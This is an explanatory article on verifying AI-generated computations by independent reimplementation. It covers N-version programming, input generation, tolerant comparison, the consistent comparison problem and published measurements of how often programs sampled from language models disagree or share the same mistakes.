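# Checking AI-generated computations by independent reimplementation

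## What it means to check a computation by writing it again

Reimplementation checks a computation by having someone write a second program from the same instructions, without looking at the first. They then run both programs on the same data and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong or the instructions are ambiguous. If they agree, the result deserves more trust, though how much more depends on how likely the two programs were to go wrong in the same way. Engineers used this technique for aircraft and railway software decades before language models could write code, and it has become interesting again because a model can now write both programs.

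Suppose a researcher gives a language model the table below and asks for the mean reaction time, leaving out anyone under 18.

| Participant | Age | Years of schooling | Reaction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 12 | 410 |
| B | 16 | 10 | 380 |
| C | 27 | missing | 530 |
| D | 45 | 16 | 450 |
| E | 52 | 14 | 470 |

The model writes a short program, which prints 443.3. Nothing about that number looks odd. The researcher opens a fresh session, gives the same instructions, and gets a program that prints 465.0. Both programs correctly leave out participant B. But the first program starts with an unrequested cleaning step that deletes every row with an empty cell, so it also drops participant C, whose schooling is missing but whose reaction time is not. The correct mean, over all four adults, is 465.

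The researcher's instructions are the specification, which states what the program should compute. Each program written from the specification is a version. A version counts as a reimplementation only if it was written without seeing the existing one. If the researcher had pasted the old program into the new session and asked for a better one, the new program could easily have kept the cleaning step.

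### Rerunning, reviewing, testing and reimplementing

Rerunning the faulty program would have printed 443.3 again. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of the theory, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the mistake. They make an exception for failures that depend on unrecorded conditions, such as what else the computer was doing. Rerunning is good at exposing these failures, as well as an unsaved random seed, an edited data file or a number miscopied into a report.

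*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2018) lists five properties that scientific code should have. As a presentation from ReScience (2021), a journal for replications of computational research, describes them, work is "repeatable" if its author can rerun the program and get the same results, and "replicable" if someone else can reimplement the model and get the same results. With a language model, the two are easy to confuse because "run it again" can mean executing the saved code or sending the prompt again, which produces a new program.

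A reviewer who reads the code might catch the cleaning step if they know the table has gaps in a column the calculation never uses. Review can also find mistakes that the current data don't trigger, which comparing outputs on those data cannot do. But review depends on the reader noticing the mistake, and readers tend to follow the reasoning already in the code.

Testing means running the program on inputs with known answers. A test table with a gap in the schooling column would have exposed the mistake, but only a tester who had already thought of gaps would have built one. Testing also needs an oracle, a trusted source of the right output. A pocket calculator can be the oracle for a table of five rows, but there may be none for a table of two million rows, because the researcher wrote the program to find an answer nobody knew.

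Reimplementation is most useful here because it requires neither a known answer nor a guess about what might go wrong. It catches any mistake that changes the output on the inputs compared, unless the other version repeats it. It cannot catch a mistake in the specification. If the researcher meant to exclude everyone under 21 but typed 18, two programs that follow the specification correctly will agree, and both will wrongly include people aged 18 to 20. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, called this danger "high conformity to the wrong specification".

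Experimenters who study the method supply an oracle, which its users lack. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) wrote their own reference program, checked it with 82 unit tests, and counted a version as failing whenever its output differed from the reference. This let them count mistakes that several versions shared, whereas a user who has only the versions can see only where they disagree.

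### The five steps

1. Write the specification. Anything it leaves open, each version will settle for itself, perhaps differently and perhaps not.
2. Obtain two or more versions, each written from the specification alone.
3. Choose the inputs. Sometimes there is only one, the real data set. Sometimes the versions can also run on thousands of generated inputs, which gives them more chances to disagree.
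4. Compare the outputs. They match if they are equal, or equal within a tolerance fixed beforehand, and otherwise they mismatch.
5. Decide what to do. After a match the user accepts the result or looks for further evidence. After a mismatch someone traces the two programs back to the point where they part. In the reaction-time example, printing the number of rows each program averaged (four against three) would locate the trouble in a minute.

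A second version can come from the same model, another model or a person. A model may give different outputs, called samples, for the same prompt because it generates text piece by piece and picks each piece partly by chance. When a setting called temperature is higher, the model picks less likely pieces more often. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) sampled programs in four programming languages from 14 models, using five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 where the model allowed temperature to be set.

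Many programs now come from coding agents rather than bare models. Ron and colleagues define a coding agent as a model combined with a harness, the software through which the model writes, runs and revises code. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are harnesses. The definition matters for step 2 because the same model in two harnesses makes two different agents, which may still make similar mistakes. An agent can also open the files in its working folder, so a true reimplementation requires keeping the existing version where the agent can't open it.

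A user can detect an error by comparing the outputs of two versions. If they differ, the user stops work until somebody finds the cause. With three or more versions, the user can instead accept the output that most of them give and carry on.

How disagreements between versions are handled affects how many mistakes are found. Bishop reports a repeat of the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Comparing the programs' outputs exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, comparison found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, although it still did as well as the alternative methods tried on the same programs. Bishop suggests that procedure explains part of the gap. In the reactor project, any discrepancy led to an analysis of all three programs, whereas the other experiments counted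 a fault as found by comparison only when a correct majority outvoted it. Under that rule, two versions that share a mistake outvote a correct third. The reactor team also retested after each repair, which reveals faults that earlier ones had hidden.

### Faults, failures and independence

A fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. Here the cleaning step is a fault and the output 443.3 is a failure. The same program would print the right mean for a table with no empty cells, which is why faults can remain in code for years. Littlewood and colleagues define the relation exactly using the program's failure set, the set of all inputs on which it gives a wrong output. A fault is the part of that set that disappears when someone corrects the mistake.

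A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. Suppose the researcher's other program had kept every row but not applied the age limit. It would have printed 448.0, the mean of all five participants. Since 443.3 is also wrong, this would be a coincident failure, but comparison would still reveal the problem because the outputs differ. If both programs had deleted the incomplete row, both would have printed 443.3, an identical wrong output that comparison cannot detect.

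Studies that use an oracle often count coincident failures whether or not the wrong outputs are the same. Almeida and colleagues, for example, evaluate a "1-out-of-2" configuration, a pair of versions that counts as failing only when both fail on the same input. Such a count is an upper limit on the errors that comparing outputs would miss, because some coincident failures will produce different wrong outputs and show up as mismatches.

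The standard yardstick for these counts is failure independence. Littlewood and colleagues complain that writers on the subject use "independent" very loosely, and that its only formal meaning here is statistical. Two programmers who never speak to each other work independently in the ordinary sense. Their programs fail independently only if

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

If two versions each fail on 2% of inputs and their failures are independent, both should fail on 0.04% of inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of shared failures as F₁ × F₂ / T, where T is the number of tests and F₁ and F₂ are the number each version fails. With 10,000 tests and 200 failures each, the expected number is 4. Two versions with exactly the same fault would share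 all 200.

Independent versions can still fail together, which is why the figure is 4 rather than zero. Two versions could fail together less often than the product of their failure probabilities if the inputs that cause one to fail tend to be inputs the other handles well. Littlewood and colleagues call this the more desirable outcome.

### N-version programming and its price

Calculating twice as a check is older than electronic machines. Littlewood and colleagues say Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, by which he meant two people. The modern form comes from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a component that might wear out, so that the others can take over if one breaks. Copies don't protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains it and all fail on the input that triggers it.

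Chen and Avizienis proposed a software counterpart in 1978 and called it N-version programming. N teams separately write the same program from one specification, all N programs run on every input, and a vote or similar rule selects the output. Avizienis later argued, as Ron and colleagues summarise, that if versions fail independently and each fails rarely, the probability that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as N grows. This argument depends on the failures being independent, but a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

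The method stayed rare because people doubted its benefit and because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* puts the cost of making N versions at around N times the cost of making one. According to Littlewood and colleagues, coding costs multiply with every version, but other costs grow more slowly, because the specification needs writing only once (if more carefully) and comparing versions can save some testing. Airbus accepted the expense for its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, as did several makers of railway signalling. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because, it said, keeping the versions separate would have restricted the conversations between software and systems engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

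Cost held back research as well. Almeida and colleagues note that the two large experiments of the period had 27 and 20 versions. For their own study, they requested 100 programs for each combination of settings and got up to 2,000 from a single model. The change matters more for everyday work than those totals suggest. Hardly anyone would have hired a second programmer to recompute a mean, but a second attempt now takes one more prompt.

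Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, argued from the new prices that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. He pointed to a project that had produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. His conclusion follows only if the five programs do not share coding mistakes. Human teams at least had different people writing each version. Nogueira and colleagues observe that models remove this separation, leaving only a choice of model, programming language and prompt. Two samples from one model come from the same training, and different models may have learned from much of the same code. The price of another version is therefore a poor guide to its value as a check. That value depends on how often two versions make the same mistake, which has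 to be measured.

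## Choosing the inputs and comparing the outputs

People run some programs on many inputs. For example, a user can compare two versions of a program that calculates the tax due on an income by running both on thousands of incomes. Other programs produce a single result. The reaction-time program reads one table and prints one mean, so comparing final outputs gives the researcher only one match or mismatch.

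For a one-off calculation, the versions should therefore also print intermediate values, such as the number of rows left after each filter, subtotals, and the coefficients of any fitted model. These values help locate a difference, as the row counts did for the reaction times, and can reveal one that the final result hides. If the researcher had only asked whether the mean was above 400 ms, both programs would have printed "yes" and nobody would have noticed the missing participant. Bishop calls this error masking. For example, if a result is true when any of several conditions is true, a mistake in one condition has no effect unless all the others are false.

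Ron and colleagues had coding agents write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They compared 241 bits of output, nearly all of which record intermediate steps, rather than the decision alone.

The specification has to require particular intermediate values, because two versions that use different methods may otherwise have none in common. Bishop warns that agreed checkpoints restrict the design of each version and could make the versions less diverse. Requiring a row count restricts the design very little compared with prescribing the order of the steps.

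The researcher can also run both versions on altered copies of the table, with some rows removed or some cells blanked. The results have no scientific interest, but they may differ between the two versions even if the results on the real table match.

### Producing inputs

The simplest way to get many inputs is to draw them at random. Ron and colleagues drew a million, with every possible value equally likely, and fixed the random seed so that every version ran on the same million. Their inputs were radar points with coordinates between −100 and 100. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a rerun of some of the programs with points drawn from distributions that peak at one value, which puts the points closer together on average. For three programs, the failure rate rose to as much as 3.9 times the original. A fourth, written in Python, failed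 less often. Changing only the random seed changed the number of failures by 10–20%. The shape of the distribution can therefore matter much more than the particular draw, so a user who knows roughly what real inputs look like should draw random ones that resemble them.

Random inputs also tend to find the same fault repeatedly, so many mismatches may have a single cause. Shape of Code's *The shadow of the input distribution* (2017) counts how often randomly generated programs triggered each fault in gcc, a widely used C compiler, and some faults turned up many times.

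Random inputs can easily miss a fault that depends on an exact coincidence. Suppose one version of the reaction-time program keeps people "over 18" and the other keeps people "18 or over". If the versions read ages in whole years from 0 to 99, they differ only for 18-year-olds, so about one random age in a hundred will reveal the difference. If they use dates of birth and differ only for people on their eighteenth birthday, about one random date in 36,000 will reveal it.

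Another method starts from a few realistic inputs, called seeds, and mutates them. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) changes values, shuffles lists and varies the format of text, but keeps the type of each value, so that a number stays a number. It uses 1,000 such inputs by default and reports that using more improved error detection only slightly. Mutated inputs look more like real data than random ones do, but they have the same gaps as the seeds. If every cell in the seed table contains a number, replacing numbers with other numbers will never produce the empty cell that triggers the faulty cleaning step.

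Mutation can also produce inputs that the specification doesn't allow. If the specification doesn't cover negative ages, two correct versions may handle a negative age differently, so a mismatch there doesn't indicate a fault. Nogueira and colleagues therefore replaced their mutated tests before the main experiment. One model-based agent wrote scripts that generated inputs, and another checked that the inputs obeyed each problem's constraints.

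Another method, symbolic execution, searches directly for an input on which two versions differ. It treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that lead to each path through the programs, and passes them to a solver. Given "over 18" and "18 or over", the solver looks for an age that satisfies only one of the conditions and returns 18. The method works poorly on long programs because the number of paths multiplies with every branch and loop.

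A search that takes less computation looks for inputs that maximize coverage, the share of the programs' lines that are executed. But *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak correlation between coverage and finding the fault when models wrote the tests from faulty code. One reason to expect this is that a program that omits a case has no lines for it, so tests can reach full coverage without including that case.

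Boundary cases such as an empty table, a single row, the largest size allowed, or a value equal to a threshold are worth adding by hand. Nogueira and colleagues used an average of 20.6 edge cases for each problem, alongside ten ordinary tests. Their versions' failures coincided even more strongly on the edge cases, so an awkward input that makes one version fail is likely to make the other fail too. Testers can also list only the boundaries they know about. If a version reads only the first 1,000 rows of a table, a tester working from the specification would have no particular reason to try 1,001.

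### Inputs written by the model that wrote the code

Asking a model for test inputs takes even less effort, but if its program doesn't handle empty cells, its test inputs may not include them either. Valentin and colleagues point out that a model's code might look better on inputs from the same model, and they avoided this problem by taking their seeds from the benchmark. Nogueira and colleagues used a model to write inputs but did not evaluate that model's programs.

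The closest measurements come from studies in which models wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently of it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw faulty code wrote many tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour. On average, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code.

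These results probably overstate the danger for reimplementation, which needs only the inputs. Its outputs are compared with the other version's, so a wrong expected output does no harm. Expected outputs seem to be a large part of the problem. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites written by models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. Models are also weak at choosing inputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that they struggled to expose the harder faults and did substantially worse than human experts. It tested models such as GPT-4.1, which are now well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

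It is safer to have the inputs written from the specification alone, by a person or a different model that hasn't seen either program.

### Deciding whether two outputs are equal

Exact equality works for whole numbers, text and yes-or-no answers, but it works badly for decimals because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Dyalog, which makes a version of the programming language APL, demonstrates this by multiplying each whole number from 1 to 8 by 0.1 and comparing the result with the same number divided by 10. The two results differ for 3, 6 and 7. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation, so two correct programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can print slightly different numbers.

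The usual remedy is a tolerance. An absolute tolerance t accepts two outputs x and y if

|x − y| ≤ t.

A relative tolerance r, in the form that Hui, in *Tolerant Comparison*, gives for APL, accepts them if

|x − y| ≤ r × max(|x|, |y|).

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 suits an amount of money, but it would treat probabilities of 0.001 and 0.009 as equal. A relative tolerance scales with the numbers but fails when one of them is zero. If one version prints 0 and the other prints 0.00000000000000001, the difference is 100% of the larger number. Different columns of a table may therefore need different rules. An example in the documentation of diffly, a tool for comparing tables, uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01 for a column of totals and a relative tolerance of 0.00001 for the rest. Someone could easily make mismatches disappear by choosing the tolerance after seeing them. In another diffly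 example, allowing timestamps to differ by two seconds raises the match rate from 70% to 90%.

A good tolerance is wider than the rounding error and narrower than the smallest mistake worth catching. Suppose a program averages two million reaction times and wrongly drops one that is 100 ms away from a mean of 465 ms. The mean moves by about 0.00005 ms, or one part in ten million. Rounding error in a double-precision sum of that length stays below one part in a billion, so a relative tolerance of one in a billion would allow for the rounding error and still catch the dropped row. Comparing means printed to one decimal place would miss it. In the repeat of the reactor-protection project that Bishop reports, the comparison missed two faults, one of which was a small computation error within the specified tolerance.

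Tolerances also complicate comparisons between three versions. With an absolute tolerance of 1, an output of 10 matches 10.8, and 10.8 matches 11.6, but 10 does not match 11.6.

If the specification doesn't fix the order of a list, the user should sort both implementations' lists before comparing them, or match their rows by an identifier. Converting the lists to sets would also remove the effect of order, but it would discard duplicates and so could hide a common mistake, counting a row twice.

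Programs that use random numbers are harder to compare. Giving two versions the same seed only helps if they use the same random number generator and draw from it in the same order, which separately written programs rarely do. One solution is to draw the random numbers once and supply them to both versions as input. Otherwise the user has to run each version many times and compare the distributions of results, which is a much less sensitive test. If two versions of a simulation each run 1,000 times, and the results have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.45, so a fault that shifts the average by 0.1 will usually go unnoticed.

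Finally, a task may have several right answers. Bishop's example is a railway control program that must stop one of two trains to let the other pass, when either choice is safe. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems from their study because they allowed multiple valid outputs. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum describes the lack of ways to handle such cases as one limit on using N-version programming in practice. Sometimes the specification can add a rule for breaking ties, or the user can compare a property that all right answers share. For example, two programs that look for the shortest route between two towns may return different routes, but the lengths should be equal, and a short extra program can check that each route exists.

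### The consistent comparison problem

Tolerances deal with small differences in the output. They don't help when a program uses a rounded number to make a decision, because a tiny difference before the decision can become a large one after it. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions making such decisions cannot be guaranteed to give consistent results.

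Suppose a program adds three risk scores and doubles a drug dose from 100 mg to 200 mg if the total is greater than 0.6. A patient has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In double precision, the order of addition changes the answer:

| Calculation | Result | Greater than 0.6? | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | yes | 200 mg |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | no | 100 mg |

Both programs follow the specification, which doesn't set the order. Their totals differ by about one part in five thousand trillion, but one dose is twice the other, so the doses would not match under any sensible tolerance.

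Moving the tolerance into the programs doesn't remove the problem. If a total counts as greater than 0.6 only when it exceeds 0.6 by some margin, the programs are just testing it against a higher threshold. Even with a margin as large as 0.1, the same problem appears at 0.7. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.7000000000000001 in that order, but to 0.7 if the program adds 0.1 and 0.4 first, so only one program doubles the dose.

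Moving the threshold can still be useful if real values never fall on the new one. The bug report *Values exactly on border of tolerance/action are shown as failing* describes a program that checks measurements against a reference value. With a reference value of 5 and a tolerance of 0.2, the program rejected 5.2 because it calculated 5.2 − 5 as 0.20000000000000018. The developers added a small margin, which should work as long as people enter values with only a few decimal places.

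Exact arithmetic, where available, removes the problem. A program could store the risk scores as 1, 2 and 3 tenths and add whole numbers, though this won't work for a calculation that needs square roots. Bishop describes another approach, in which versions running side by side agree on a value before any of them acts on it. For a check made afterwards, the user only needs to print the number that each version compared with the threshold. If the two numbers differ only by rounding error but fall on opposite sides of the threshold, rounding caused the mismatch. Leaving out inputs near the threshold would prevent these false alarms but would also remove the only inputs that can distinguish "over 18" from "18 or over".

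Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same function for comparing real numbers, which came with the original missile specification. How to compare angles was still ambiguous.

### Comparing C compilers

Compiler testing shows what comparison can achieve when separately written versions already exist. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can execute. The C language has a published standard, which serves as the specification, and several organisations have written compilers for it. Each test input is a C program.

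*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The test system compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results, and compares the outputs, a method called differential testing. When it finishes, each program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables, so an error in almost any variable should change the output. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the testers suspect the third.

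Most of the work went into ensuring that every program had only one right answer. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer grow too large, after which a compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. A program that depended on either could produce different checksums when compiled by different correct compilers. Csmith avoids some of these hazards by never generating certain constructions, and others by analysing the program as it generates it or by adding run-time checks.

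Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of gcc miscompiled a five-line function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. The gcc developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority. Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, but only in parts the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues argue that these results show the inadequacy of fixed collections of tests, which compiler developers had mainly relied on.

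Csmith could only find compiler bugs involving the parts of C that it generated. In 2011 it did not generate strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, the format behind the rounding problems above. Leaving out floating-point numbers let checksums be compared exactly, but the tests could then reveal little about how compilers handle such numbers. The comparison also could not detect a bug that made every compiler produce the same wrong checksum.

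## What a match and a mismatch establish

If a specification allows only one right output for each input, a mismatch between two versions proves that at least one is wrong. It doesn't show which, and both may be wrong. A match proves much less, because two versions also match when both make the same mistake.

### From disagreements to errors

How often versions disagree sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. Valentin and colleagues prove this for programs sampled from one model. Take two samples, A and B, and an input on which they disagree. Either A is wrong on that input, or B is, or both are. It follows that

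P(A and B disagree) ≤ P(A is wrong) + P(B is wrong).

The same model wrote both programs from the same prompt, so before anyone looks at them they are equally likely to be wrong, and

P(disagree) ≤ 2 × P(wrong).

If programs sampled from a model disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%. For one particular pair, the two error rates only have to add up to at least 10%, so one program could be perfect and the other wrong on a tenth of inputs.

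An exact count shows what the inequality leaves out:

P(disagree) = 2 × P(wrong) − P(both wrong) − P(both wrong with the same output).

The rate at which two programs disagree is at most twice their error rate. The disagreement rate is lower when both fail on the same input, because doubling the error rate counts that input twice, but it produces at most one disagreement, and none if the wrong outputs are identical. If a model makes the same mistake in every program it writes, the programs never disagree, even if they are wrong on every input. Disagreement can therefore show that the error rate is at least 5%, for example, but agreement alone cannot set an upper limit on it.

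### When a mismatch is a false alarm

Valentin and colleagues write that a check based on disagreement "never produces false positives". If a model's programs are always right, they always agree, so the check flags nothing. But *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, assumes that every task has a correct program that always gives the same output for the same input.

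That assumption fails when a task has several right answers, such as two equally short routes, and when rounding puts the results of two correct programs on opposite sides of a threshold, as in the drug-dose example. It also fails when the specification leaves a case open, as the reaction-time instructions do for a participant whose age is missing.

A mismatch of this sort points to a problem in the specification rather than an error in the code. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made programs vary more, both between models and between samples from one model. It suggests that developers should generate several programs and treat differences between them as a sign of ambiguity.

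Agreement, however, is poor evidence that a specification is clear. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a task about deleting repeated connections. The wording could mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or all but one. An example supplied with the task showed that every copy should be deleted. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for the task, and all 20 kept one copy. A specification can leave something open without making the samples differ, as the title of *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) states.

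### How many errors disagreement catches

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 16 models and two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and the hand-checked version of MBPP (426 tasks). Every task has a reference solution. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs per task and, for each input, compared the outputs of two programs picked at random from the ten. They also compared randomly picked programs with the reference solution, which served as the oracle.

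| Average over 16 models | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which samples disagreed | 66% | 69% |
| Error rate, all tasks | 11% | 30% |
| Error rate, tasks with no disagreement | 5% | 19% |

About a third of the tasks with errors therefore produced no warning. A user who ran all ten programs on every input, rather than one random pair, would find at least as many disagreements on those inputs and might catch somewhat more errors. Relying on the inequality alone would have been very optimistic. Samples disagreed on 5.6% of HumanEval comparisons and 12% of MBPP comparisons, which guarantees only that the error rates were at least 2.8% and 6%.

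For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of programs:

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors flagged, HumanEval | Tasks with errors flagged, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 58% | 64% |
| 10 | 70% | 72% |
| 25 | 83% | 77% |
| 50 | 82% | 81% |

Adding a second program gives the most improvement for the money, and most of the total gain comes by the tenth. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost for MBPP from about $9 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cost almost nothing and increased the flagged share from 56% to 76% on HumanEval and from 54% to about 80% on MBPP. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 added only about six percentage points on either benchmark.

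Some of these gains may come from how the researchers measured detection. Raising the temperature or sampling more programs also produces more mistakes that only one program makes. These mistakes are easy to catch, and they add tasks both to the flagged group and to the group with errors. The flagged share can therefore rise even if the mistakes that all the programs make are never caught.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Disagreement flagged over 90% of the tasks with errors for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that made many mistakes. On HumanEval it flagged only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the two models with the lowest error rates. Opus was wrong on 6.3% of inputs overall and on 6.0% where no disagreement appeared, so a user could learn almost nothing from the lack of disagreement. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the low flagging rates, because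 DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate and disagreement flagged 75% of its tasks with errors. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the experiment can't show which pattern current models follow.

Faulty benchmark tasks probably make the check look worse than it is. On MBPP, every model had an error rate of about 23% or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, was wrong on 29.6% of inputs, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on 30.4%. On HumanEval, however, Gemini made fewer than half as many errors. When a much better model hardly improves the score, the tasks may be at fault. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong.

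If a reference solution is wrong, ten correct programs will agree with each other and the study will count the task as one whose errors went undetected. The real share of missed errors would then be lower than a third. But if the description is ambiguous and all ten programs adopt a reading the user didn't intend, the user gets a wrong result without warning, so the experiment is right to count a miss. The published averages don't show how many misses came from each cause.

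Both benchmarks are also old and easy. OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021 and Google published MBPP soon after. The models' training data may have included the solutions, which could make their programs more alike as well as more accurate. Two versions of a forty-step data analysis also have many more chances to differ, and to go wrong, than two versions of a ten-line function. The percentages above shouldn't be applied to such an analysis.

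### How many matching inputs are enough

Suppose two versions match on every input a user tries. If they actually disagree on a share ε of all inputs, then N randomly drawn inputs will all match with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the user needs at least

N = log δ / log(1 − ε)

inputs, rounded up. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is 299. In other words, if two versions disagreed on 1% of inputs or more, a run of 299 matches would happen less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a disagreement rate of 0.1% to the same standard takes 2,995 inputs.

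Rarer faults require many more test inputs. The two programs in the earlier example differ only for people on their eighteenth birthday, so about one random date of birth in 36,000 reveals the difference. Testing 299 inputs would find it less than 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 108,000.

The bound from Valentin and colleagues applies to the model's programs in general, because their procedure draws two new programs and a new input at every step. A user who tests the same two programs on new inputs learns only about that pair. In both cases the inputs have to be random draws from the kind of data that matters, which mutated seeds may not be.

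The bound limits only how often the two versions disagree, and they can agree while both are wrong. If both versions of the reaction-time program wrongly delete every row with an empty cell, they will match on all 299 tables, and testing more tables won't reveal the error.

### How much a match should raise confidence

What a match is worth depends on how often the second version would repeat a wrong output. Let w be the probability that the first version is wrong, r the probability that the second gives the same output when the first is wrong, and m the probability that it gives the same output when the first is right. By Bayes' rule,

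P(first is wrong, given a match) = w × r / (w × r + (1 − w) × m).

Suppose that before the comparison, the first version has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the second version matches a right output 90% of the time. The 90% is higher than 80% because a task that one program gets right is probably easier than average.

| How often the second version repeats a wrong output | Chance of a match | Chance the first is wrong, after a match |
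|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 73% | 1.4% |
| 50% of the time | 82% | 12% |
| Always, because the versions are identical | 100% | 20% |

The outputs of identical versions always match, whether they are right or wrong, so m is 1 and a match is no evidence that the output is right. The table also shows why a high match rate isn't reassuring by itself, because as the versions become more alike, matches become more common and each one is weaker evidence.

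The form of the output also affects how likely two wrong programs are to agree. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", two wrong programs must agree. Two programs that print a table of fifty decimals will almost never print the same wrong table unless they share a mistake.

The averages from the 16-model experiment give a rough idea of r for two samples from the same model. Rearranging the exact count above gives

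P(both wrong) + P(both wrong with the same output) = 2 × P(wrong) − P(disagree).

On MBPP the error rate was 30%. The disagreement rate was 12%, or about 13% after excluding the one in ten comparisons, on average, that randomly paired a program with itself. Twice the error rate minus the disagreement rate is about 47%, which equals the probability that both programs are wrong plus the probability that they give the same wrong output. The first probability can't exceed the 30% error rate, so the second is at least 17%. When one sample was wrong, another sample from the same model therefore gave the same wrong output more than half the time. The same calculation for HumanEval gives at least 40%.

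On these figures, a match on a single input lowered the chance of error from 30% to 19% at best on MBPP, and from 11% to about 5% at best on HumanEval. Wrong reference solutions make the problem look worse than it is, particularly on MBPP. Even so, for two samples from one model, the 50% row of the table looks far more realistic than the 5% row.

The same approach can estimate how often both versions are wrong when they disagree. Suppose the second version is also right 80% of the time, and wrong outputs repeat 5% of the time. Only the first version is right in 8% of cases, only the second in another 8%, and both are wrong in different ways in 11%. Mismatches therefore make up 27% of cases, and in about two fifths of them neither version is right. Choosing whichever program looks better is thus a poor substitute for tracing the difference to its source.

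### Agreement as a confidence signal

Some tools use agreement as a confidence score. They run several sampled programs and accept the result if enough of the outputs match. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without human-written answers, assumes that correct programs produce identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) argues, however, that correlated errors make even a clear majority unreliable. In one of its examples, a model wrote a program and, separately, a formal condition that the output had to satisfy. Both contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed.

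Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often wrong programs agree on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. They drew six programs per problem from each of two small models and kept the easy problems where at least three of the six were wrong. In 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, at least five of the six programs gave identical outputs on every test. The share fell to 6% when three programs came from each model. How often different models make the same mistakes varies with the models and the task.

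These figures leave out problems on which only one or two programs were wrong and five identical wrong programs were therefore impossible, so the figures overstate how often agreement is misleading across all problems. But they show that wrong programs often fail in the same way on problems that are hard for the model, where a user most needs a warning.

Agreement between outputs is still a better guide to correctness than the probabilities the model assigned to the text it generated. Across seven models, Wei and colleagues found correlations of about −0.6 to −0.74 between how much the programs' behaviour varied and their correctness, so programs that behaved more alike were more often right. For the corresponding measure based on text probabilities, the correlations ranged from moderate in the expected direction to weak in the opposite direction.

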